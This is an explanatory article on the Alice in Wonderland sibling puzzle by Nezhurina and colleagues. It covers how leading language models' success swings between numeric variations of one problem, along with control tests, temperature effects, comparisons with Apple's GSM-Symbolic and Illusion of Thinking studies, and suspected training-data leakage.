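# Marianna Nezhurina and the Alice in Wonderland problem: what large swings between versions of one problem show about generalization

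## The Alice problem and the swings it revealed

The Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem is a puzzle about brothers and sisters that researchers use to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model is told that "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters", with small numbers in place of N and M, and must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. Most adults can work it out in a few seconds. In 2024 four researchers reported that most leading models of the time got it wrong. The few better models could be right almost every time with one pair of numbers and wrong almost every time with another.

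Marianna Nezhurina, who works at the AI lab LAION and at the Juelich Supercomputing Center in Germany, found the puzzle. A bibliography page under her name, *Marianna Nezhurina*, lists at least 14 papers between 2022 and 2025, including work on open training data and on baselines for comparing models. The Alice study first appeared as a preprint, *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), with the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in its subtitle. A revised and extended version with a narrower claim, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in January 2026. "Generalization" here means applying one solution to every problem that has the same structure.

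The contribution statement at the end of the journal version credits Nezhurina with discovering the original problem and running the first experiments, in which one model after another failed. She also wrote much of the code for the experiments and the analysis. Jenia Jitsev, also of LAION and Juelich, led the project, devised some of the later versions of the problem and ran a large share of the experiments. Lucia Cipolina-Kun and Mehdi Cherti also ran experiments and collected data, and all four wrote the paper.

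### The puzzle and its four variations

Nezhurina and colleagues wanted an easy problem, so they simplified mathematics-competition tasks for children aged seven to ten. They expected most leading models to solve the result, but most models failed the first version the researchers tried, in which Alice had four brothers and one sister.

If that one sister is named Beth, the family has four boys and two girls, Alice and Beth. Each boy has both girls as sisters, so the answer is 2. In general, a brother's sisters are Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. The number of brothers doesn't affect it. The solution assumes that all the children share the same parents, which is how nearly anyone would read the question.

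The tempting wrong answer is M. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave it when Alice had four sisters and one brother. Its response correctly stated that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but concluded that he has four, and added that it had double-checked the logic and found no mistakes. With three brothers and three sisters, the same model first reached three, then added Alice and correctly answered four. Meta's Llama 3 70B made a stranger mistake when Alice had four brothers and one sister, treating the one sister as Alice herself. *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), the Helmholtz research association's notice of the preprint, reprinted an answer of this kind, which included a drum roll before the wrong number.

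For the systematic tests, the authors treated the puzzle as a template with slots for numbers and filled it in four ways. They call each filled-in copy a variation.

| Variation | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

Variations 3 and 4 use the same two numbers with the roles exchanged. The order of mention also changes, with the sisters first in variations 2 and 3. In early experiments, many models seemed to apply an arbitrary arithmetic operation to the numbers in the text, so Nezhurina and colleagues picked numbers for which a single such operation would rarely give the right answer by luck. The exception is variation 3, where the right answer is 5 and 4 + 1 = 5. A model that just added the two numbers would get that variation right and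 fail the other three.

### Prompts, trials and rates

Small changes in wording can affect how well a language model does, so the authors paired each variation of the problem with three kinds of prompt. The STANDARD prompt tells the model to solve the problem. The THINKING prompt tells it to think carefully first and check its reasoning for mistakes, and a second, nearly identical version adds the words "step by step". The RESTRICTED prompt forbids any text except the answer, which leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning. All the prompts specify a fixed format for the final answer so that a script can read it.

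A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Nezhurina and colleagues tested each model at least 30 times on each combination of variation and prompt type, and 60 times in the GPT-4 experiment they use as their main illustration. The correct response rate is the share of right answers.

A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each next word according to the probabilities it has computed, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely one. The authors used 0.1, which raises the odds between two candidate words to the tenth power, so a preference of 60 to 40 becomes about 98 to 2. This pushes correct response rates towards 0 or 1 and probably explains some of the starkness of the results. However, the authors also ran control experiments with other settings and report that the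 main pattern stayed the same.

They also checked answers by hand and corrected the scores where weaker models had reached the right number through entirely wrong reasoning, because several mistakes happened to cancel out. When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was also correct.

### Low averages and wide swings

The first finding of the journal version concerns conventional language models, meaning those without special training to reason at length before they answer. Averaged over the four variations and over the STANDARD and THINKING prompts, GPT-4o reached a correct response rate of 0.589, Claude 3 Opus 0.507 and GPT-4 0.480. No other conventional model in the comparison passed 0.4. Many scored close to 0, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, never solved the puzzle at all. (The figure of slightly above 60% for GPT-4o that Helmholtz gave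 in 2024 comes from the preprint, which averaged over a different set of prompts.)

OpenAI released the tested version of GPT-4 in June 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and Claude 3 Opus and Command R+ came out between them. The rates describe models from 2023 and 2024 and do not show how current models would perform.

The second finding, which gave the journal version its title, is that success rates swung widely between variations of the same problem. GPT-4's overall rate was about one half, but its rate went up to 1 on variation 4, with four brothers and one sister, and dropped close to 0 on variation 3, with four sisters and one brother. The gap appeared under all three prompt types, including the one that asked the model to think carefully and double-check, and it is far wider than chance would produce in 60 trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also showed large swings between variations.

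An invented example shows why the average conceals this. Suppose that model A has a correct response rate of 0.6 on each of the four variations, while model B has rates of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. Both average 0.6. Model A is equally unreliable on all four, which is easy to remedy by asking the question many times and taking the most common answer. That answer will nearly always be right if the right answer comes up 60% of the time. This method doesn't help model B on the last variation, where every answer is wrong, and it lowers accuracy on the third if the wrong answers agree with one another. Someone who tested model B on only one variation could conclude that it was perfect or hopeless, depending on the numbers in that variation.

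The real models resemble model B. Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus most often answered 4 on variation 3 under the THINKING prompt. That is M, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. On variation 4 all three most often answered 2, which is M + 1. They usually left Alice out when counting her brother's sisters in variation 3 and usually included her in variation 4. Blind addition cannot explain this, because it would have made variation 3 the easy one.

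The evidence for swings on the original puzzle comes from a small group of models, because most of the models tested scored near 0 on every version and had no room to swing. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also showed swings on two reworded versions of the puzzle, one of which replaces the siblings with friends, so the effect does not depend on the original wording.

A user could hardly have spotted the errors from the tone of the answers. When prompted to state their confidence, the models mostly expressed high certainty in wrong solutions. Command R+ called its wrong answer "definitive". It also produced three wrong solutions, and recommended one, when asked for three different solutions and a choice among them. Models often stuck to a wrong answer even when users insisted in a longer conversation that it was wrong.

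### The mismatch with benchmark scores

These results drew attention because the models had a reputation for being good at arithmetic puzzles. That reputation came largely from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions on which developers report scores. On GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems, Command R+ scored about 71% and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored about 89%. Both scored 0 on the AIW problem. Mistral Large and Llama 3 70B came fairly close to GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but fell far behind it on the AIW problem.

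Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks don't measure what people think they measure. They argue that if a model can pass hundreds of harder word problems but still can't count a boy's sisters, its high score is poor evidence of robust reasoning, meaning reasoning that keeps working when irrelevant details change. They suspect that part of the explanation is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. They also object to how companies used the scores, and cite the announcements of Command R+ and Mosaic's DBRX as advertising that presented language models to businesses as dependable problem solvers. They take no position in the paper on whether AI poses an existential risk, and their results do not imply one.

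The preprint drew a lot of attention before any peer review. "We are being overwhelmed by discussions and inquiries", Jitsev said in the Helmholtz notice of July 2024.

The mismatch may arise because the AIW problem tests for a narrow error that a model better at mathematics overall can still make more often. The authors' table gives some support for this reading. Llama 2 70B scored about 57% on GSM8K and averaged 0.30 on the AIW problem, while its successor, Llama 3 70B, scored 93% on GSM8K and averaged 0.05 on AIW. (These two averages include the RESTRICTED prompt, so they are not comparable with the rates given earlier for GPT-4 and the others, and the order of the two models reverses in the authors' ranking for the THINKING prompts.) It is also possible that GSM8K overstates the newer model's ability, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from low averages on one puzzle. The swings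 are stronger evidence, because there the same model succeeds and fails at what looks like the same task. The authors support this evidence with control problems, which are easier questions about the same family that the models mostly answered well.

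## Do the swings show weak generalization?

Nezhurina and colleagues get from the swings to weak generalization in four steps:

1. The four variations pose one problem, with the same structure and the same difficulty.
2. A model that has grasped the structure will do about equally well on all four.
3. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus do very well on some and very badly on others.
4. So these models fail to infer the structure that the variations share. The authors call this a generalization deficit.

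Nezhurina and her coauthors describe the changes between variations as irrelevant to solving the problem. The number of sisters does change the answer, but it doesn't change the method, so the success rate should stay constant. Someone who knows the method might make an occasional mistake, but is unlikely to fail almost every time with four sisters and almost never with one.

If the conclusion is wrong, then either the swings have some other cause or the variations are less alike than they look.

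### Chance

Chance is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss. If a model's true success rate on a prompt is p and it answers n times, the measured rate typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. With 60 trials, the standard error is at most 0.065, which occurs when p is one half. For the difference between two such rates, the maximum is 0.091. GPT-4's rates on variations 3 and 4 differ by almost 1.0, about ten times that maximum. If GPT-4's true rate were one half on every variation, the chance of three or fewer right answers in 60 trials would be about 1 in 30 trillion.

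Smaller gaps call for more caution. Some combinations of model, variation and prompt had only 30 trials, so the standard error of a difference between them can reach 0.13. A gap of 0.2 between two mid-range rates could easily be noise.

This calculation covers only chance in a model's answers to one exact prompt. There were four prompts, and running more trials doesn't add any. Nezhurina and colleagues limited both numbers to 7 or less, which allows 49 pairs, or 98 prompts if either sex can come first. Sixty trials on each of the 49 pairs would take 2,940 responses per model and would show whether near-total failure is common or confined to a few pairs. The researchers name the lack of diversity in their variations as a key limitation.

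### Missing skills

A model that couldn't parse the sentence, understand families or add should fail on every variation, but GPT-4 solves variation 4 nearly every time. Nezhurina and her colleagues also tested these skills directly with three control problems, called AIW Light, which keep the opening statement about Alice's brothers and sisters but change the question.

| Control question | Correct answer | Skill it tests |
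|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and carrying out an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Recognizing Alice as a girl and counting her |

Nezhurina and her colleagues picked numbers for the controls that make the correct answers 7, 3, 5 and 2, as in the original problem, so a model's trouble with producing a particular number can't explain a difference in scores between the two. They ran 60 trials on each variation. Models that had scored near 0 on the original did well on the controls, and the swings between variations mostly vanished.

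The most telling comparison involves variation 3, "Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother", where GPT-4 almost always fails. The same sentence opens one variation of the siblings control and one of the total-girls control. When asked how many siblings Alice has, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered 5 in all 60 trials. They evidently can read the sentence, but they start to fail when the question asks about her brother's sisters.

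NuminaMath-7B is the one exception to the good control results. This small model, which had won a mathematics competition for AI systems in July 2024, scored near 0 on the original problem, and its scores still varied widely between versions of the total-girls control. Nezhurina and colleagues count this as further evidence of a generalization deficit. It also weakens the control for that model, because the model is unreliable at one of the component skills even when that skill is tested by itself.

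More generally, the controls test the parts of the solution but not the step that joins them. The original problem describes the family relative to Alice, and to solve it a model has to switch to her brother's viewpoint and recognize that Alice is now one of the sisters to count. In the total-girls question, the model has to count every girl, so Alice is hard to forget. The question about Alice's sister also requires a change of viewpoint, but a model can answer it by copying the number of brothers from the text. A model that followed the crude rule "Alice's siblings have the same siblings as Alice" would pass that control but give the wrong answer, M, on the original problem. A control for the missing step would ask whether Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

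The controls rule out trouble with reading or arithmetic for the better models. But missing this single step would produce the same results, so the controls don't show that those models missed the whole structure of the problem.

### Are the variations equally hard?

The four variations differ in order of mention as well as in their numbers, and variation 3 has a singular "brother" and variation 4 a singular "sister". If these details cause the swings, the models are sensitive to phrasing, which is a real weakness, but a different one from failing to generalize a method from four sisters to six.

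A test that the authors devised for another purpose helps here. They added the words "Alice is female" to the problem, which is redundant because the original already refers to Alice as "she". Average success rates rose, but the swings remained. Nezhurina and colleagues report that GPT-4o then scored close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 and dropped heavily on variations 1 and 3. Variations 2 and 3 both put the sisters first, and variations 1 and 4 both put the brothers first, so the order of mention can't be the whole explanation. Neither can the singular nouns, because variations 1 and 2 have none and GPT-4o did well on only one of them. GPT-4o succeeded when Alice had one or two sisters and struggled when she had four or six. (It also succeeded whenever the brothers outnumbered the sisters, and four prompts are too few to separate these two patterns.)

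Nezhurina and her colleagues also added 60 to every number, which gave Alice 63 brothers and 66 sisters in variation 1. The swings persisted, so they aren't limited to small numbers. Most models also did worse on average than they had with the small numbers. This test does less to answer the objection about wording, because the prompts kept the original order and even the singular nouns, as in "61 brother" in variation 3.

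The choice of variations can also make large swings look more typical than they are. In the 2024 preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues say that they arrived at the four variations after rounds of experimentation with different numbers and orderings. They did this to make lucky guesses less likely, but they had already noticed that small changes to the numbers could shift success rates a great deal, so the set they chose may show larger swings than a random set would. I don't think this selection can explain the swings away, though, since GPT-4's failure on variation 3 held up over 60 trials and under three kinds of prompt.

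The best reply to both objections is a harder puzzle called AIW Colleague Circles, whose versions differ only in one number, M. Alice has three male colleagues and M female colleagues, and everyone in this circle is a colleague of everyone else. Bob has two female colleagues and one male colleague, who form a second circle of the same kind. A woman named Matilda belongs to both circles, and nobody else in Bob's circle has colleagues outside it. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has.

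In Alice's circle, Matilda's female colleagues are Alice and the other M − 1 women, for a total of M. Bob's circle adds one more woman, so the answer is M + 1. The six variations set M to 6, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5 and keep the rest of the text the same, including the order in which the people appear. Most of the models that did reasonably well on at least one variation still showed strong swings.

That rules out word order as a general explanation. However, Nezhurina and her colleagues deliberately made this puzzle harder after OpenAI's o1-preview had solved their earlier ones, so it provides less evidence about very simple problems. Also, the comparisons they highlight are between the variation with M = 1 and others. That variation may be easier because Matilda is the only woman in Alice's circle besides Alice, so a solver can list the women by name instead of reasoning about an unnamed group.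 Variation 4 of the original puzzle is a similar special case, with only one sister.

The objection that the variations aren't equally hard counts against weak generalization only if some of them would also be harder for a solver who knew the method. If a model does worse on a version with six sisters than on a version with one merely because its training included fewer such puzzles, that is what weak generalization would look like.

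### Temperature and majority voting

The trials ran at a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies small preferences between words. Suppose, for illustration, that a single word decides whether the model counts Alice, and that at a temperature of 1 the model picks the right word 60% of the time on one variation and 40% of the time on another. At 0.1 these rates become about 98% and 2%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to more than 95.

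Nobody can use this arithmetic to convert the published rates back to a temperature of 1, because real answers involve many word choices. Nezhurina and colleagues say in a parenthesis that other settings left the main pattern unchanged, but they give no rates, so the remark is better evidence that the swings exist than that they are as large as reported.

The most common answers offer a partial check. In the one-word illustration, a lower temperature makes the most likely word even more likely but never changes which word that is. The better models' most common answer was wrong on variation 3 and right on variation 4. If the illustration is roughly right, the models' most likely reading of the question really does change between the two variations, and temperature only makes the change look sharper.

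Nezhurina and her colleagues therefore rule out majority voting as a remedy on the hard variations, but they sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.1. People who use majority voting usually sample at a higher temperature, so that the model tries different lines of reasoning. On variation 3, several of these might then lead to the correct answer, 5, and together produce more votes than the single most likely line of reasoning, which leads to 4. The results at 0.1 don't exclude this possibility.

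Weaker models, by contrast, most often answered variation 4 with 1, which is again M. A model that always answers M is consistently wrong, so its success rate does not swing. The absence of swings is therefore a good sign only when the success rate is high.

### No reasoning, fragile reasoning or one misreading

Nezhurina and colleagues have become more careful in describing the result, at least in the title, where "generalization deficits" replaced "complete reasoning breakdown". Their account of the models' reasoning changed less than the title. In 2024 they already wrote that the better models' ability to reason is "not entirely missing, but is very fragile". In the March 2025 version of the preprint, they write that "the reasoning is not entirely absent", but in the same discussion they still say that "one can speak of complete reasoning breakdown" in most of the tested models.

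Højer (2025) goes further in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, arguing that language models don't reason in the usual sense of the word and citing the Alice preprint among papers that expose their logical shortcomings. Højer treats a model as a function that takes the text so far and returns probabilities for the next word. If this function respected logic, changing the text without changing its logic should leave those probabilities almost the same. Formally, the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event, should stay below some small ε.

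The Alice variations don't quite fit this definition, because the right answer changes from 7 to 3 when six sisters become two. Changing only the number of brothers would fit, but each of the four variations has a different number of sisters. Adding "Alice is female" also fits, and it changed the results. However, Højer also says that such measurements would show only how stable a model is. The case against the models being able to reason rests on the fact that they are trained to reproduce regularities in text, and the swings illustrate that case without proving it.

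Nezhurina and colleagues have evidence against the claim that the models don't reason at all. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave fully correct explanations along with correct answers, and they argue in the 2024 preprint that a model couldn't do this by accident. Højer could answer that a correct explanation is another regularity the model has learned from text. The dispute is largely about what should count as reasoning, and more trials of the Alice problem won't settle it.

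The narrowest reading is that the models make one specific mistake, leaving out the person whose relatives the text describes. The better models' answers support this reading, since almost all of them are M or M + 1. So does the "Alice is female" test, where a reminder about the omitted person raised the average. The swings still need explaining, because a model that always misread the question would always fail, whereas GPT-4 makes the mistake with some numbers and avoids it with others. That inconsistency is a failure to generalize, even if it concerns a single step.

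It is unclear how far the failure extends. Nezhurina and her coauthors call the deficit generic because they found swings on several versions of the problem. But nearly all of those versions have the answer M + 1, and in the version with friends a model can make the same mistake of forgetting to count Alice. The control problems, which remove this source of error or make it easy to spot, produced few swings. Support for a broader weakness therefore has to come from other kinds of task. Zhao (2025) provides some in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types*. After changing the format, wording and irrelevant content of questions, Zhao concludes that language models rely heavily on superficial cues.

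## How the finding compares with Apple's GSM-Symbolic

In October 2024, a few months after the Alice preprint, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, almost all of them Apple researchers, applied a similar method to a hundred templates based on problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) cites the Alice preprint as evidence that the reasoning of language models is fragile, and it reaches a similar conclusion. Nezhurina and her coauthors think Apple's results don't prove this for the stronger models.

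### From school problems to templates

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 of them at random and made templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots. One original problem involves 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 bouncy balls. Other numbers can fill the slots if they add up correctly, and some templates have further conditions, such as requiring a division to leave no remainder.

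The researchers filled each template 50 times and arranged the 5,000 resulting questions into 50 test sets, each with one copy of every template. They tested 25 models, most of them small. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, and the models always chose the most likely next word, except for OpenAI's o1 models, which didn't allow this setting. A selection of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Average over 50 new sets | Standard deviation between sets | With an irrelevant statement |
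|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |

Most models did worse on the new sets than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Scores on the best and worst new sets were about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini and more than 12 points apart for Gemma 2 9B. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

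The weaker models lost more accuracy as problems got longer. One template is about the price of a phone call whose rate falls after ten minutes. A harder version adds another fall in the rate, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Across all such templates, Phi-3.5-mini's average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and to 44.8% with two. GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 93.9% and then to 88.0%, and o1-preview's didn't decline.

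The last column of the table comes from GSM-NoOp, a version in which each problem contains a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original problems to 18% on GSM-NoOp. Some models, including Phi-3-mini's close relatives, did hardly any better when shown eight solved copies of the same problem without the extra statement.

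Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. On this account, a model matches a problem to similar ones in its training data and imitates their solution steps, so it subtracts when told that some fruit are smaller because such statements usually called for subtraction in the training problems.

### Why 0.07 and 0.67 are not comparable

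Nezhurina and colleagues say Apple's approach is similar to theirs, but they consider its evidence inconclusive for strong models. They report that GPT-4o's fluctuation is 0.07 on GSM-Symbolic and 0.67 on the Alice problem, and that Llama 3 8B averages above 0.69 on GSM-Symbolic but below 0.15 on the Alice problem. They suggest that problems like those in GSM8K had leaked into the training data and hidden the models' weakness.

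However, the 0.67 is a gap between two variations of one template, while the 0.07 matches the gap between GPT-4o's scores on its best and worst test sets, roughly 98% and 91%. Each set mixes a hundred templates, so if GPT-4o went from always solving one template to never solving it, its score would fall by only one point.

Suppose a model always solves 90 of the templates and solves each of the other 10 with only half of the numbers that can be put into it. Its average score is 0.95. From set to set, the number of right answers among those ten has a standard deviation of √(10 × ½ × ½), or about 1.6, which is 0.016 of the whole set. The highest and lowest of 50 scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the range is about 0.07. This hypothetical model has the same average and range as GPT-4o, even though its results on a tenth of the templates vary as much as possible.

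The same arithmetic limits how large the measure can get. If the fillings of different templates are independent, a template that a model solves for a share p of its fillings adds p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, to the variance of the number of right answers. Even a model that solved every template for half of its fillings would have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a typical range of about 0.22, so no model could be expected to reach a range of 0.67, however much its answers varied between fillings.

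GPT-4o's measured standard deviation of 0.0187 is 1.87 right answers per 100 questions, which gives a variance of about 3.5. Each template can add at most ¼ to that variance, so at least 14 templates must have contributed, though an estimate from 50 sets is rough. GPT-4o therefore solved a fair number of templates with some fillings and failed them with others. That doesn't make them equivalents of the Alice problem, because a slip in an awkward multiplication counts the same here as a misunderstanding of the problem. Always choosing the most likely word can also exaggerate swings, as the low temperature can in the Alice study.

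Results for each template would show how large these swings were, but Apple's paper doesn't give them for the main test. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) provide the closest substitute in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models on the same 5,000 questions and estimated how much the templates differ in difficulty for each model, measured in log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the standard deviation between templates was 3.16 and the average success rate was 69.9%. If the log-odds follow the bell curve that their statistical model assumes, about one template in eight has a success rate below 15%. The Alice problem may resemble the templates on which Llama 3 8B does worst, so the model's failure on it is compatible with a good average over a hundred other problems.

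So a leak isn't needed to explain either contrast. If the original problems had leaked, GPT-4o should have scored higher on them than on the new versions, but it scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new ones. A broader leak is still possible. Nezhurina and her coauthors also consider synthetic training problems that imitate GSM8K, which could raise both scores equally and leave no gap.

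### Is the drop on new numbers real?

Apple's researchers treat the spread in scores between question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov dispute this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a re-analysis for a machine learning conference. They point out that scores on a 100-question test would vary even if a model reasoned the same way every time and only made occasional arithmetic mistakes. If Phi-2 had a 41.4% chance of answering each question correctly, random variation alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.9 points between sets, but the measured one is 3.6. For GPT-4o, the expected figure is 2.2 and the measured one is 1.9. The measured spreads are probably smaller because some templates are reliably easy and others reliably hard.

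The drop in the average is uncertain because each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 questions, which leaves a large margin of error. Ivanova and colleagues found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while Llama 3 8B did significantly better. Even this count is unreliable, because Apple's table lists identical averages for the base and instruction-trained versions of several models, apparently by mistake. Two of the four significant results, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, depend on those rows. When Długosz and colleagues retested Gemma 7B, they found a drop of 0.3 points, compared with Apple's 24.

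Ivanova and colleagues did find some evidence of a general decline when they took one model from each of seven families. If there were no real difference, a decline this consistent would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or 4% with a different choice of models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They grant that their results lose significance under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem solves it every time, whatever names it uses, rather than having a 95% chance of solving it. They add a plot for Gemma 2 9B, which failed some renamed copies of problems it had solved in their original form.

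This standard is reasonable, if strict. Testing whether a model treats copies of a problem alike requires results for each problem, as in the Alice study, and an average over a hundred problems is of little use. The plot provides the right kind of evidence. Its copies also keep the original numbers, so harder arithmetic doesn't complicate the comparison.

The main test does require it. Apple's template for the toy problem draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in such a problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

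Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over a four-step solution, this difference would lower accuracy by about two points. Apple's table shows a drop of 7.9 points for this model, and the 2026 re-run shows 3.4, so arithmetic explains a small part of the drop by Apple's measurement but most of it by the re-run's.

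The re-run provides the most complete evidence on the smaller models. Długosz and colleagues confirm that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. When each model was tested separately, eight of the 20 showed a significant change in score. After a correction for the false positives that can arise from running 20 tests, only Phi-2's change remained significant, a drop from 60.0% to 39.7%. The other drops may still be real, since 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions and 100 original questions are too few to detect a modest change.

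Phi-2's drop, the clearest of all, looks like a problem with calculation. When the researchers had the model write a short program for a computer to run, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the new versions, so it could evidently turn the new stories into the right operations about as well as the old ones. For the better models on the Alice problem, the controls had already ruled out trouble with arithmetic.

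### Irrelevant or merely ambiguous?

The drops on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. The dispute over GSM-NoOp is about whether the added statements are irrelevant. Apple didn't release the questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting statements in the same style. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and at first found drops much like Apple's.

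They then asked GPT-5.5 to remove every statement that a sensible reader might take into account, which left only 117 of 945 questions. On these, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because Apple's study also tested that model, so progress since 2024 can't explain why the effect vanished.

The filter may have been too strict, though. It removed a remark that some goods had been on sale "last month", which has no bearing on what they cost now. Because a language model judged relevance, the filter may have kept mainly statements that language models easily ignore. However, the drops also disappeared when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. Ambiguity probably accounts for much of the GSM-NoOp effect, but some of the mistakes in Apple's paper are hard to excuse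 as reasonable readings. When asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off the bill because prices had been 10% lower last year.

On GSM-NoOp, models err by using information they should ignore, whereas the better models' usual mistake on the Alice problem is to leave Alice out of the count. The GSM-NoOp results therefore neither confirm nor undermine the Alice finding.

### Fixed and rising difficulty

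In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and other Apple researchers took a different approach, testing reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need at least 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Nezhurina and colleagues object that larger puzzles are harder and also need longer solutions, so a model may fail for reasons other than an inability to generalize. In the best-known published objection, Alex Lawsen argues that the longest solutions exceeded the amount of text the models could produce, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A correct answer to the Alice problem takes a few sentences whatever the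 numbers are, so running out of space can't explain the swings in accuracy between its versions.

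## Reasoning models, newer models and leaked test problems

Some later models solved the Alice problem almost every time. They may have been better at generalizing, or their training data may have included the problem, which had been online since May 2024.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. When Nezhurina and colleagues tested it, its success rate was close to 1 on all four variations of the original problem, and it also did well when they replaced Alice with Bob. Its success rate collapsed on AIW Ext, a similar version that they hadn't published before the model came out. In one variation of AIW Ext, Alice has three sisters and a brother named Bob, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Bob and his six brothers are all Alice's brothers. As in the original, the solver has to count the person whose relatives the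 text describes.

Nezhurina and her colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data, and tested whether a leak could have this effect. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that scored near 0 on the original problem, and trained it further on examples generated from the original template, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The retrained model scored close to 1 on most variations of the original and did well on the Bob version, but still did poorly on AIW Ext. Training on examples of a problem can therefore remove the swings between its versions without teaching the model to solve a closely related problem.

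This makes a leak plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but doesn't prove one. AIW Ext may simply be harder for models of this kind. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released two months before the problem was public, averaged about one half on the original and also scored low on AIW Ext. A leak can't explain that gap, although it is smaller than the newer model's. There was also little time for a leak. Developers usually finish most of a model's training well before release, so a problem published in May would probably have had to enter during the last stages. Only a search of Anthropic's training data could show whether the problem leaked.

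Results on AIW+, a harder puzzle that asks how many cousins Alice has, complicate the leak theory. In one variation, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice and her siblings, so the other three are cousins. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces and two sons, which adds 5 − 3 + 2 = 4 cousins, for a total of seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly 0.4 on this puzzle without strong swings between variations, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus stayed below 0.2. The authors suggest that exposure may explain this result too. But if training on the original problem didn't help Llama with AIW Ext, it is unlikely to have helped Claude with AIW+. Either AIW+ had also leaked, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at such puzzles.

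### Reasoning models on AIW Friends

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, began to appear in September 2024. For its main tests of these models, the team used AIW+, the Colleague Circles puzzle and AIW Friends, in which friends replace the siblings. It left out the original problem and AIW Ext because both might have leaked by then.

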